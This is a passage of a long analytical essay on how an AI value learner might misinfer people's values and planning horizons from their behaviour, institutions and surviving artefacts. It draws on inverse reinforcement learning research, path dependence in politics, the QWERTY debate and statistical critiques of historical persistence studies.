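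The horizon started fairly long, fell sharply as the data increased, and then gradually rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with very few demonstrations needs a long horizon to infer anything about states the demonstrations don't cover.

They also show how to choose a horizon without knowing the true one. The learner sets aside 20% of the demonstrations, tries 20 discount factors on the rest, and keeps whichever best predicts the 20% it set aside. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's behaviour, and clearly better than using the true discount factor.

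### Predicting people and knowing what they value

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the wrong discount factor can't guarantee a reward function anywhere near the true one. The result from Xu and colleagues doesn't seem to contradict this, because they measure whether the learner acts like the expert rather than whether its reward function is right. They also test the learner in the same environment, while it plans with the same short horizon it used to infer the reward.

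The sapling example shows how both results can be true. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 predicts Alice perfectly, because the 4 points it wrongly assigns to the sapling exactly make up for the future value it leaves out. If a blight starts killing saplings before they bear fruit, Alice will stop wanting them, but the learner will still assign each one 4 points and may keep planting them on her behalf. Even without a blight, the learner would go wrong if it began to plan with her true discount factor, because it would count part of the fruit's value twice.

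The horizon that a learner finds most predictive of people's behaviour isn't a measurement of how far ahead they look. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one method with plenty of data made few errors even at very short horizons, because it could copy the expert's action in almost every state. That is close to an implausible explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which people simply enjoy whatever they do.

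For a robot that puts cups away in a kitchen where little changes, the horizon that best predicts people's behaviour is probably the right one. An AI that decides whether to replace a bridge or change a law is acting in circumstances its data didn't cover, so it needs to know which parts of people's behaviour were meant to achieve something later.

### What a single bridge lacks

An AI that finds one stone bridge can't use any of these methods in their current form. They require data on how often people choose each option, and one bridge shows a single choice. The AI doesn't know how the builders would have responded to different news about the future, and it has no second group of builders who wanted the same things but were less patient. It also can't set aside a fifth of its data to test its guess, because it has only one observation.

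Comparing several things made by the same people can sometimes help. Suppose the village has twelve bridges, and stone would have cost the same amount more than timber for each. The nine on ordinary roads are stone. The other three are timber, and are on the road to a quarry that had ten years of stone left when they were built. If the villagers had looked only ten years ahead or less, the two kinds of road would have seemed the same to them, and they would have used the same material for both. The AI can therefore infer that they looked more than ten years ahead, without knowing the price of stone or how much they cared about durability.

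This is another exclusion restriction, and it could be wrong. The villagers may have cared less about closures on the quarry road because only the quarrymen used it. They may also not have known how much stone was left. The AI can't find that out from the bridges, so it would need other evidence, such as the quarry's accounts.

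## Institutions that outlast the reasons for them

The same villagers chose the material for all twelve bridges, and a stone bridge stays where they put it. A parliament or a pension scheme, by contrast, lasts only if people keep running it, and most of those people had no say in how it began. An AI can observe what such an institution does now, but it then has to work out whether anyone ever wanted that, and if so, who.

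A functional explanation assumes that an institution exists because of something useful it does. Political scientists in the field of historical institutionalism, which studies how institutions develop over long periods, have collected many cases in which this assumption fails. RLSP relies on much the same reasoning about Alice's room, since it looks for values that would make the room's present state a good result of her efforts.

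Pierson (2011), in *The Limits of Design*, accepts functional explanations as hypotheses but objects when political scientists treat them as conclusions. With a little ingenuity, an analyst can find a function for almost any institution, but that doesn't mean anybody created it to perform that function.

### What the makers had in mind

The people who create an institution may not be looking far ahead. Henry Clay, who led the US House of Representatives in the early nineteenth century, set up its committee system with his allies to gain short-term advantages. The committees later became central to how Congress works. According to the research Pierson cites, Clay neither foresaw nor wanted this. An AI that assumes a planning horizon of $H = 50$ years would infer that he wanted most of this outcome.

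The people who set up an institution may also have cared more about what seemed proper than about what would work. Sociologists have found the same organisational forms in very different countries, and they suspect that the founders were trying to look legitimate. This is the same problem as the forty villages that shared one awkward custom, with governments in place of the villages and perhaps a ministry in place of the custom.

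Sometimes the makers want an effect they would not admit to. *Complexity in Institutional Reform* (Faguet, 2025) introduces 14 case studies of reforms, many of which politicians designed around private goals. In 2008 Rwanda switched its schools to English, and the government said this would help the economy. The researchers who studied the case conclude that the real aim was to push French-speaking Hutus out of public jobs. Most teachers spoke no English and the government didn't train them, so literacy fell. An AI that looked at literacy would learn nothing about the motive. It would need some reason to look at who held the senior jobs afterwards.

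Faguet also compares two programmes that gave power to local governments. In Pakistan, General Musharraf wanted to stay in office, so his planners kept political parties out of local elections and made it hard to tell who was responsible for what. A new government abolished the system in 2008, and nobody complained. In Bolivia, the ruling party wanted to weaken its regional rivals and win rural votes. It expected to do well in competitive local elections, so it designed a system that worked, and by 2008 even a powerful president couldn't undo it. Its makers were about as self-interested as Musharraf, but the system lasted because voters came to value it.

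Even public-spirited founders who plan far ahead can misjudge the future. The founders of the Canadian federation wanted a strong central government, partly because they had just watched the United States fight a civil war. They left the provinces some matters that seemed minor at the time. Those matters became enormously important when governments later took on welfare and managing the economy, and Canada is now much less centralised than the United States. An AI that inferred the founders' wishes from the present system would wrongly conclude that they wanted a decentralised country.

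The people who create an institution also have to think about who will run it after them. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes an argument by the political scientist Terry Moe that politicians sometimes build agencies that even they can't control, because otherwise their opponents could control them after the next election. An AI that finds a slow agency tied up in rules may therefore conclude that its makers valued caution, when they may only have feared losing power.

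### When the effects do explain the institution

Pierson thinks a functional explanation can be right in two kinds of situation. In one, the makers cared about the effects, looked far enough ahead and predicted them accurately. In the other, the makers may have done none of this, but later people noticed problems and fixed them, or competitors with better arrangements took over. The second situation requires change to be reasonably easy.

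Suppose twenty bakers open shops in a town and choose their recipes more or less at random. Customers stop going to the bad ones, and after ten years six shops are left. Their bread will suit the town well, although no baker planned for that. An AI can learn from the surviving recipes what people in the town like to eat without knowing how far ahead the bakers were looking, which it couldn't learn from the recipes anyway.

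So competition makes an institution's effects informative, but mainly about the people who select it. Even in this very favourable case, we would be wrong to treat the bread as evidence of what the bakers wanted.

Political institutions seldom face this sort of test. Countries compete with each other, and so do parties, but a country has only one electoral law at a time, so that law has no rival within the country. Learning is also harder in politics. A baker can see the takings every evening, but a legislator may have to wait fifteen years to learn whether a reform worked, and by then many other things will have changed. Pierson adds that people tend to absorb information that fits their existing political beliefs and filter out the rest, so mistaken beliefs can reinforce themselves.

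### Officials who pay now for later benefits

In 1981, an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the US public pension system. Pierson quotes Stockman's reply that he wouldn't waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The reply suggests a planning horizon of a few years at most, but in 1983 the same administration agreed to a reform that almost immediately raised taxes and cut benefits, at a cost of more than half a per cent of GDP a year. Officials projected that the reform would keep the system solvent until 2060.

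Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, tries to explain why governments sometimes do this. He compares the American pension reforms of 1977 and 1983 with the one Margaret Thatcher's government passed in Britain in 1986. The British reform cut pensions much more deeply, so political scientists usually consider it more radical, but the cuts took full effect only in 2010 and cost almost nobody money in the early years. The 1977 reform was the largest peacetime tax increase in American history up to that point.

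Politicians need some protection from angry voters before they will do such a thing, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Thatcher, with a huge majority and a divided opposition, was safer than either Carter or Reagan. Jacobs argues that organised groups, such as unions and employers' associations, make the difference. They care about the distant future because their members will be living in it, and they will accept costs now to avoid larger ones later, though they would much rather make somebody else pay. In Britain, where a single party controlled the government, the groups close to it could shift the burden onto future pensioners. In the United States, power was so widely divided that each group could block the others from doing this, which left paying early as the best option.

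The evidence comes from three reforms in two countries, with a shorter look at Canada, so the theory could easily be wrong in places. But the cases are a serious problem for any learner that treats the planning horizon as a fixed trait of officials, because Reagan's officials planned either two years ahead or eighty, depending on what the powerful groups around them could do without consequences.

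The dates in a law can also mislead. The British reform was written in 1986 with effects in 2010 and beyond, so an AI might assume the reformers were patient. The test of patience is whether anyone gave something up early. The year the money runs out is no better a guide. Official projections now put the Social Security shortfall in the early 2030s, and an AI that used this date would conclude that the reformers of 1983 were planning for about 50 years, when in fact they were planning for 77 and got the forecast wrong.

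### QWERTY

An institution can also last because leaving it gets harder the longer people use it. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that each step in one direction makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. The economist W. Brian Arthur found four conditions that tend to produce it: starting something new is expensive, people get better at what they already do, people benefit more from an option when others also use it, and people back the option they expect to win. Pierson uses "path dependence" only for processes of this kind, since the looser meaning, that the past affects the present, is true of nearly everything.

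The famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. In the late 1860s and early 1870s, Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, kept rearranging the keys of his typewriter to stop the metal arms from jamming, and ended up with something close to QWERTY. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), this gave the layout only a small lead. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival typewriters were appearing that didn't jam and had more sensible keyboards.

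Then people learned to touch-type on QWERTY keyboards. Firms wanted typewriters that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most firms had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists couldn't easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. By the mid-1890s it was becoming the standard, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

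David believed the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's layout typed so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a 1956 government study failed to confirm the Navy's results, and later research showed little or no advantage for Dvorak. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case of people staying with an inferior product. Kay (2011), however, tested some of the stories about QWERTY's origins in *Separating Myth from Probability* and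 strongly sided with David and Arthur. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, write that David's article left many people with two misconceptions.

Those who doubt that Dvorak is much faster than QWERTY seem to have the better evidence. But even if the two keyboards are equally good, an AI trying to learn what people value can't conclude from a century of people choosing QWERTY that they like it more than the alternatives.

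Both sides of the debate over path dependence more or less agree that institutions can outlast the reasons for them. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, distinguishes three cases. The first is harmless, like a man who parts his hair on the left all his life because he happened to start that way. The second is a decision that turned out badly although nobody could have known it would. The third and worst is a mistake that people could have avoided or could still profitably correct. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets rarely make the third kind of mistake, because anyone who spots one can make money by fixing it, but they accept that the first two cases are common. Even the first is enough to mislead a learner that treats the man's parting each morning as a new decision.

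Railways may be a better example than keyboards because we know what their engineers wanted. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, new railways have nearly always adopted the track width of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred a different one. In those cases, an AI that inferred the engineers' preferences from the tracks alone would get them wrong.

### Balls in an urn

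A simple game called a Pólya urn shows how large the error can be. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each draw stands for a person choosing between two options, and the next person is more likely to choose the more popular one. David and Pierson both use the game to explain increasing returns.

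After two draws, the chance of two reds is $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13$. The chance of two blacks is also a third, which leaves a third for one of each. The same pattern holds however long the game goes on. In 100 draws, every particular order of 80 reds and 20 blacks has the same probability, because the same numbers get multiplied together in a different order. Adding up all the orders gives

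$$P(80 \text{ red}) = \binom{100}{80}\,\frac{80!\;20!}{101!} = \frac{1}{101}$$

The 80s and 20s cancel, so any other split would give the same answer. An 80–20 split is as likely as 50–50 or 100–0, and no player prefers either red or black.

If people chose independently and had no preference, an 80–20 split would have a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. A learner that assumes independent choices will therefore rule out indifference. The last column of the table shows the odds it would give that people choose red 80% of the time because they like it, rather than choosing at random.

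| Choices | Split | Probability if independent and indifferent | Probability in the urn | Learner's odds that people prefer red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8–2 | 4.4% | 1 in 11 | 7 to 1 |
| 100 | 80–20 | 4 in 10 billion | 1 in 101 | 235 million to 1 |
| 1,000 | 800–200 | less than 1 in $10^{85}$ | 1 in 1,001 | more than $10^{83}$ to 1 |

Here, a longer history makes the learner more certain of something false. It observes the extra choices correctly and misses only that people were copying each other. With Alice's vase, a longer history at least supported the right conclusion, as long as she really did decide afresh each day.

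A learner that knew about the copying could still learn something from people's choices. Suppose that liking red multiplies the odds of choosing it by four. Early on, when the urn is evenly balanced, a person picks red with probability 80% if people like red and 50% if they don't, so a red pick favours a liking for red by 1.6 to 1. Later, when 99 balls in 100 are red, nearly everyone picks red in either case, and a red pick favours a liking for red by only about 1.008 to 1. It would take around sixty of these late picks to provide as much evidence as one early pick.

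But if someone picks black when 99 balls in 100 are red, that is evidence of about 4 to 1 against their preferring red. So in a process like this, an AI should pay most attention to the people who chose before there was a majority and to those who later went against it. To do this, it must know what was popular when each person chose, which a snapshot of the present doesn't show.

The urn is only an analogy. Real people don't copy in exact proportion to what they see, and Pierson suspects that many social processes have only a few possible endings, whereas the urn has a whole range. David also admits that one story about typewriters can't show how much of the world works this way. Quite possibly, most of it doesn't. But the learner's confidence in the table is so extreme that, with 100 choices, allowing even a 1% chance of strong copying would cut the odds against indifference from hundreds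 of millions to one down to about a thousand to one.

### Why officials leave things alone

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and harder to escape. Citizens with a bad constitution usually can't switch to another, as workers with a bad employer can. People also adapt to the rules they live under. Pierson repeats the economic historian Douglass North's example that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. An AI that watched these people might conclude that they had always wanted to be pirates, when they were responding to what their institutions rewarded.

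People with authority can also use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, and their opponents may eventually stop resisting. Open conflict then disappears because one side has lost. If an AI assumes the lack of conflict means everyone is content, it will make its worst mistakes about the people with the least power.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect investors to correct bad choices in markets, since an investor who backs a better product can keep the profits. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better electoral system or buy shares in it. In *Path Dependence*, a later encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that less is known about cases outside markets.

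What officials do instead depends on a calculation much like the bridge builders'. Suppose an old licensing law wastes $w$ a year, and replacing it would cost 100 in money, effort and annoyed supporters. Officials who look $H$ years ahead will replace it only if

$$wH > 100$$

Suppose legislators would have to spend 100 to repeal a law that wastes public money every year. If they look four years ahead, to the next election, they will keep the law as long as it wastes no more than 25 a year. An AI that assumes they looked 50 years ahead will conclude that the law wastes no more than 2 a year. If the law actually wastes 20 a year, it will cost the public 1,000 over 50 years, but the AI will infer that people are nearly satisfied with it.

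Suppose the law has lasted for a century, through 25 governments. If every government faced the same costs and looked four years ahead, an AI could have predicted the last 24 decisions from the first, so it learns almost nothing more from them.

The AI would learn something from further years of survival if replacing the law had become cheaper during them. After a war or revolution, when half the laws are being rewritten anyway, replacing this one might cost only 20. If officials with a four-year horizon still left it alone, they can't have thought it wasted more than 5 a year. The AI learns more from one survival like this than from decades of ordinary ones. The cost can also rise, because firms hire licensing experts and lawyers build careers around the law. If replacing it comes to cost 400, the law can waste up to 100 a year and still survive.

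Pierson points out that many political systems require several bodies to agree to a change, and some constitutions let the people who would lose from a reform block it. Suppose four bodies must all approve the repeal of a law, and each independently has a 70% chance of doing so. The repeal passes about 24% of the time ($0.7^4$), so the law will probably survive even though each body would probably approve its repeal.

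Governments can sometimes abandon an established arrangement more easily than markets can, because they can order everyone to change at once. Pierson thinks Britain's move to metric units worked because switching was fairly easy once everybody did it together. He thinks governments are much less likely to succeed when the change itself is difficult.

### Changing an institution from the inside

Institutions can also change gradually, without being replaced. Thelen (2013), in *Comment les institutions évoluent*, criticises theories that divide history neatly into long periods when nothing changes and short ones when everything does. With Wolfgang Streeck and James Mahoney, she has described several kinds of gradual change. In *layering*, people add new rules without removing the old ones. In *conversion*, they keep the rules but use them for a new purpose. In *drift*, they leave the rules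 alone while the world changes around them, so the same rules have different effects.

Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* begins with the British House of Lords, which grew out of informal talks between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century. By the early nineteenth century, it was a hereditary body at the centre of British politics. An AI would have trouble choosing a starting state for the House of Lords because nobody designed it.

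An institution that people keep adjusting is more than a relic of its founders. What later generations changed or left alone is some evidence of what they wanted. The urn model is therefore too pessimistic as a picture of politics, because it doesn't let anyone remove or repaint a ball.

The quality of the evidence depends on who could make changes. Capoccia argues that the people who already hold power in an institution can often decide when reform is discussed, and use this to delay or prevent it. An AI that sees an institution being carefully maintained may therefore be learning about a few dozen insiders.

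The US Senate illustrates all of this. Its designers meant it to represent the states, so they had state legislatures choose the senators. According to Pierson, senators who wanted more independence gradually freed themselves from their legislatures' supervision, which is a case of conversion. In 1913, the Seventeenth Amendment let voters elect senators directly, but this mostly confirmed a change that had already happened. An AI that started from the modern Senate and assumed that its designers got what they wanted would wrongly conclude that they wanted senators to answer to the voters.

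The amendment is good evidence about the people who passed it. Amending the Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so many people must have wanted direct elections, or at least not minded them.

Each state has also had two senators from the beginning. In 1790, the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and today the largest has nearly 70 times as many. This is an example of drift, because the same rule now gives people in small states a much bigger advantage. An AI might see that Americans have kept the rule for more than two centuries, even while changing how they elect senators, and conclude that they must be strongly attached to it.

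The US Constitution says that no state can lose its equal share of senators without its own consent. A small state has every reason to refuse, so the rule would probably have survived whether most Americans loved it or hated it. Its long history is therefore very weak evidence of what they want.

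## What survival over centuries says about values

The rule that gives every state two senators has lasted because it is almost impossible to change. Values might instead last because parents pass them on to their children. If they do, an AI could learn something about living people from what their distant ancestors did, and a long history length would make sense. RLSP assumes that values last, because its Alice has the same values at the first step as at the last, but over five centuries "Alice" would be about twenty generations of people.

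Economists use persistence studies to test whether a condition in the distant past predicts attitudes or institutions today. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, counted 75 such studies in ten leading economics journals since 2001.

### Ploughs, pogroms and free cities

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn argue that plough farming divided work more sharply between men and women, and that this division persisted after people stopped using ploughs. They compared about 140 countries and found that fewer women are in the labour force where more of the population's ancestors used ploughs. Jaime Sevilla re-ran the comparison in *Persistence*, a review of seven such studies for the book *What We Owe the Future*. A country one standard deviation above average in ancestral plough use was about a third of a standard deviation below average in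 women's participation. The result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the fact that the study looked at five outcomes, any of which might have shown a link by chance.

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and residents of many towns murdered their Jewish neighbors. The second study, *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtlaender and Voth, 2011), uses these pogroms as a sign of how antisemitic each town already was, and tests whether the same towns were more antisemitic nearly 600 years later. It has data on over 1,400 towns. Of the 299 with usable medieval records, 218 had pogroms. In towns with a medieval pogrom, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely as elsewhere, and the Nazi share of the 1928 vote was 1.5 times as high.

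Towns with a medieval pogrom were six times as likely to have an attack in the 1920s, but Sevilla puts the standardised effect at only 0.11, using 320 towns. Both figures can be right if attacks were rare. For example, if attacks happened in 1% of the towns without a medieval pogrom and 6% of the towns with one, the correlation would be about 0.11, and 94% of the towns with a medieval pogrom would have had no attack in the 1920s. An AI could therefore infer very little about a town from its medieval history alone.

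Jews largely disappeared from Germany for centuries after the Middle Ages, so profit can't explain why antisemitism lasted there. Voigtlaender and Voth suggest that it passed down locally because people rarely moved or married between towns. They found no persistence in towns of the Hanseatic League, where hostility to outsiders would have hurt long-distance trade, or in towns that grew quickly. Sevilla points out that medieval pogroms don't significantly predict the anti-Jewish riots of the early nineteenth century, and that the link with the Nazi vote is gone by 1933. Voigtlaender and Voth reply that the old antisemitism surfaces only under certain conditions. That may be true, but it would be hard to refute, because it is consistent both with finding a link and with not finding one.

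In the third study, *Long-Term Persistence* (2016), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales compare Italian towns that governed themselves in the Middle Ages with towns that didn't. They argue that self-government gave citizens a lasting belief in their own ability to get things done, which still makes their descendants more public-spirited. The table shows Sevilla's results from repeating the analysis. The full dataset has more than 5,000 towns.

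| Sign of civic spirit | Period | Standardised effect of medieval self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit groups per person | 2000s | 0.02 |
| Cheating in school maths tests | 2000s | 0.00 |
| A local organ-donation group | 2000s | 0.19 |
| A gold medal for resisting fascism | 1943–45 | 0.37 |

The medals are the strongest result. To check whether self-government was the cause, Sevilla compared towns with and without a bishop. Towns with one could become independent more easily, since a bishop could threaten to excommunicate people who didn't cooperate. The effect on medals fell to 0.11 but remained significant. However, the same method showed no effect on people's belief in their own abilities, which is the mechanism that Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales propose. Something may have lasted from 1176 to 1943, but it doesn't seem to be this belief, and it may have faded since.

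### What people take with them when they move

A persistent difference between two places can have causes other than values. Women in one country may work less because of its tax law, childcare or industries, whatever they and their families would prefer. Researchers can partly separate values from these other causes by studying the children of immigrants who grew up in the same country. They share its laws and job market, so any difference between them that is still related to their parents' origins probably came from their families.

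The plough result does poorly on this test. Among 79,697 American women whose mothers came from 126 countries, Sevilla found an effect of −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Adding a control for income makes it −0.03 and borderline significant, but income may partly be a result of whether women work, in which case the control distorts the estimate. If ploughs did have a lasting effect, it seems to have come mainly through things that stay behind when people emigrate.

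Sevilla thinks the best case for inherited values is a study by Schulz and colleagues (2019) of the medieval Western Church, which broke up extended families by opposing customs such as cousin marriage. People whose mothers came from places with longer exposure to this Church are more individualistic, even when they grew up elsewhere in Europe. The effect was 0.12 among 45,196 such people, 0.49 between countries, and only 0.03 between regions of Europe. An AI that judged a particular family's beliefs by the difference between countries would probably greatly exaggerate the Church's influence.

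Sometimes a past institution seems to have no lasting effect on values. *Persistence* (Voth, 2020), a survey that shares its title with Sevilla's review, describes a test in the Central African Republic of whether life under the old Kuba kingdom, which had a strong state, had left people more honest. Descendants of the kingdom's subjects were no more honest than anyone else.

### Hills that line up by chance

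All three main studies compare places, and neighbouring places tend to be alike. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, explains why this is a problem. If a map showed each town's average income as height, it would have broad hills and valleys, because rich towns are mostly near other rich towns. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, would have them too. Since each map has only a few, the hills on one will often happen to line up with the hills or valleys on the other. A standard test treats every town as separate evidence, so it counts hundreds of coincidences when there are only a handful.

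Researchers usually judge a link by its t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is a measure of uncertainty. If the towns were independent and there was no real effect, t would be beyond 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time. In a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns and two unrelated variables that clustered about as much as real ones do. The t statistic was beyond 2 in 38% of runs, beyond 3 in 21% and beyond 4 in 8%. An average over these 250 towns was about as uncertain as an average over 12 independent ones.

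Kelly found in 2019 that only about a quarter of 27 published persistence results were robust to this problem. In *Understanding Persistence* (Kelly, 2020), simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the effects in 25 studies by more than half. Conley and Kelly then examined 30 studies, including the ones on ploughs and pogroms but not the one on Italian cities.

They began with a placebo test, in which they replaced the real history with random noise that clusters on the map in the same way. A sound method should find a significant effect for about 5% of these fake histories. The median study's method found one for 27%, and the plough study's method did so for 30%. They also kept the real history and replaced the present-day data with a smooth trend across the map plus clustered noise. For 14 of the 30 original results, they couldn't rule out that the real present-day data had arisen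 this way, without any influence from the past.

Finally, they re-estimated every result, first adding simple controls for location. They then replaced these controls with a more flexible description of the broad trends across the map and treated a few large regions, usually four, as the independent units. The table gives the p-value at each stage, the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were no real effect.

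| Link tested | Places | Original p-value | With simple trends | With the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughs and women's participation | 139 | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Close kinship and individualism | 85 | below 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.28 |

Only two of the 30 results were still significant at the usual 5% level. When Conley and Kelly split the data by region, the effect reversed in at least one region in about two thirds of the studies.

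This is strong evidence that the original studies were overconfident, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong. With only four regions, the t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to count as significant, so the corrected test will miss many real effects. Controlling for broad trends can also remove a real effect. If ploughs changed gender roles across most of Europe and Asia, that change would itself be a broad trend. Conley and Kelly accept that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial, and say the available data can't settle which.

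The pogrom study is probably more reliable than the table suggests. Conley and Kelly tested the Nazi vote, which clusters heavily, but the attacks of the 1920s showed no sign of leftover clustering in Sevilla's replication. Voigtlaender and Voth also compared nearby towns directly, which greatly reduces the problem of broad trends. For example, Göppingen attacked its Jews in the fourteenth century, but Kirchheim, within 25 kilometres, did not.

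### Where the dispute stands

Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, replied in the 2020 survey that persistence is real and that researchers should now focus on how it works and when it breaks down. Voth finds studies more convincing when they compare like with like, such as antisemitism then and now, and is sceptical of some of the more ambitious claims. One well-known paper reports that a region's technology in 1000 BC predicts its income today. Voth finds this puzzling because the same technology poorly predicts how things stood in the year 0 or in 1500. In the abstract of the handbook version of *Persistence*, Voth warns against a "ritualistic invocation of cultural mechanisms" where economic geography might explain the pattern.

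Sevilla also concludes that the seven studies provide moderate evidence of long-term effects, although many results weakened on inspection. Averaging the studies gives a correlation of about 0.28 and a causal effect of about 0.11. Sevilla calls these averages naive, and they are probably too high because the review used the results from each paper that had best withstood criticism. Two studies, the one on Italian cities and one on the slave trade and mistrust in Africa, account for almost all the weight in the causal average.

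Better statistics haven't settled the matter, partly because researchers can correct for clustering in several respectable ways. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (Kelly, 2021), different corrections gave t statistics from 0.9 to 2.5 for the same study, so a researcher could report a significant effect or little evidence of one.

The two sides have since moved closer on method. Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025. In the same year, Becker, Boll and Voth published *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*, with software that tests whether data cluster so strongly that the usual corrections fail. In their example, two unrelated variables simulated across 722 areas of the United States give a t statistic of 4.05. A version of the paper came out in the *Stata Journal* in 2026 as *Testing and Correcting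 for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*. Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, thus now supplies tools for catching the kind of error that Kelly described. Which older findings would pass these tests is still an open question, so an AI shouldn't treat any one of them as established.

### How quickly values fade

Even if values do pass from parents to children, small losses add up. Suppose the correlation between one generation's values and the next is $\rho$, and each generation learns only from the one before. After $n$ generations, the correlation is

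$$\rho^n$$

The table assumes 25 years per generation. The last column is roughly the gap between the Black Death and the 1920s.

| Correlation between generations | After 100 years | After 250 years | After 575 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

An AI can use these correlations to weight old evidence. If it learns that people 250 years ago cared about their common land two standard deviations more than average, and $\rho$ is 0.8, its best guess is that their descendants care roughly 0.2 standard deviations more than average. An AI that assumed no change would overestimate the difference about ninefold. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the old evidence is practically useless.

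$\rho$ would have to be about 0.91 to give the pogrom study's 0.11 after 23 generations. That seems very high for parents and children, but the study is about towns, and a town can be more stable than its families. Suppose children take half their values from their parents and half from the town around them. They may resemble their own parents only moderately, yet the town's average never changes. But if a fifth of each generation came from elsewhere, with values typical of the whole country, the town's difference from the rest of the country would shrink by a fifth each generation, leaving 11% after ten generations. This fits with Voigtlaender and Voth finding no persistence in towns that grew quickly.

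The formula can also make values fade too fast. People read old books and live under old laws, so they can pick up values from ancestors much further back than their parents. A value may also last because its cause does, as when a fishing village values caution for centuries because the sea remains dangerous. The correlation would then level off instead of falling to zero. Sevilla found no clear relationship between the length of time and the size of the effect across the seven studies, but seven very different studies are too few to show one.

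A high correlation also doesn't mean that people still want what their ancestors wanted. Voth notes that attitudes to homosexuality, corporal punishment and women's work have changed beyond recognition in about 40 years. Persistence studies can miss such changes because they measure whether *differences* between places last. Suppose disapproval of women working fell from 90% to 30% of people in one town and from 70% to 10% in another. A persistence study would find perfect persistence because the gap is still 20 points, even though disapproval fell by 60 points in both towns. To learn what people in either town value now, an AI needs recent evidence of how common each view is.

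### The buildings that fell down

Old things are also a biased sample of what people made. Suppose a town put up 1,000 buildings several centuries ago, and the builders meant 100 of them to last. If 30% of those 100 are still standing, along with 0.3% of the other 900, then 30 of the first group survive and about three of the second. About 92% of the surviving buildings were therefore built to last, although only 10% of the original ones were. An AI that judges the builders by what is still standing will wrongly conclude that nearly all of them planned for centuries.

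The AI can correct for this by dividing the number of survivors of each kind by that kind's survival rate. But it needs to know the rates, and it can't count the buildings that were lost. If it assumes that 0.1% of ordinary buildings survive, it will conclude that about 4% of the originals were built to last. If it assumes 1%, it will conclude that 27% were. Old tax rolls or excavated foundations would help more than a closer look at the buildings that remain.

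Survivorship can also remove the comparisons that reveal a planning horizon, such as the one between the village's nine stone bridges and the three timber ones on its quarry road. An AI that arrives after 300 years, when the timber has rotted, will find only the stone bridges and may conclude that the villagers valued stone for its own sake.

Written records also have gaps. Voigtlaender and Voth rely partly on memorial books in which Jewish communities listed their dead. Where no attack is recorded, they sometimes can't be certain that any Jews lived in the town at the time. Published research is incomplete in a similar way, because striking results are more likely to reach a journal. Sevilla estimates that if the plough's true effect is about as large as related research suggests, a statistically significant result from a study like the one on ploughs would exaggerate it by a factor of about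 nine.

### Makers, keepers and the living

Churches from Cologne to Brandenburg once displayed sculptures of Jews in degrading contact with a pig, and Voigtlaender and Voth note that many still do. Such a sculpture is good evidence of what its makers thought of Jews, but much weaker evidence of what the church's later caretakers thought. They may have shared the hatred, never noticed the sculpture, or lacked the money to replace the stonework. An AI that inferred the congregation's present values from the sculpture could be badly wrong.

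If the AI is supposed to serve people alive now, the makers' values matter mainly as evidence of what living people value, and after several centuries they are usually poor evidence. Living people may want to honour the wishes of the dead, as they do when they carry out a will, but then the AI is acting on a value of the living, and it can ask them about it. The persistence studies have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Although Voigtlaender and Voth have also examined German surveys of racial attitudes from the 1990s and 2000s, most of the people whose antisemitism they measured for the period 1920 to 1945 are now dead.

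The people who maintained an old building often tell us more about current values than the people who built it, because some of them are still alive. Suppose a church is 800 years old and its parish paid for a new roof 25 years ago. If values correlate at 0.8 from one generation to the next, the builders' values get a weight of less than 0.001, while the values of the people who paid for the roof get 0.8. The new roof shows that they wanted to keep the church dry enough to pay for it, but not that they approved of every carving inside. If they had also put up a plaque condemning one of the carvings, the plaque would be better evidence of their values than the carving's 800 years of survival.

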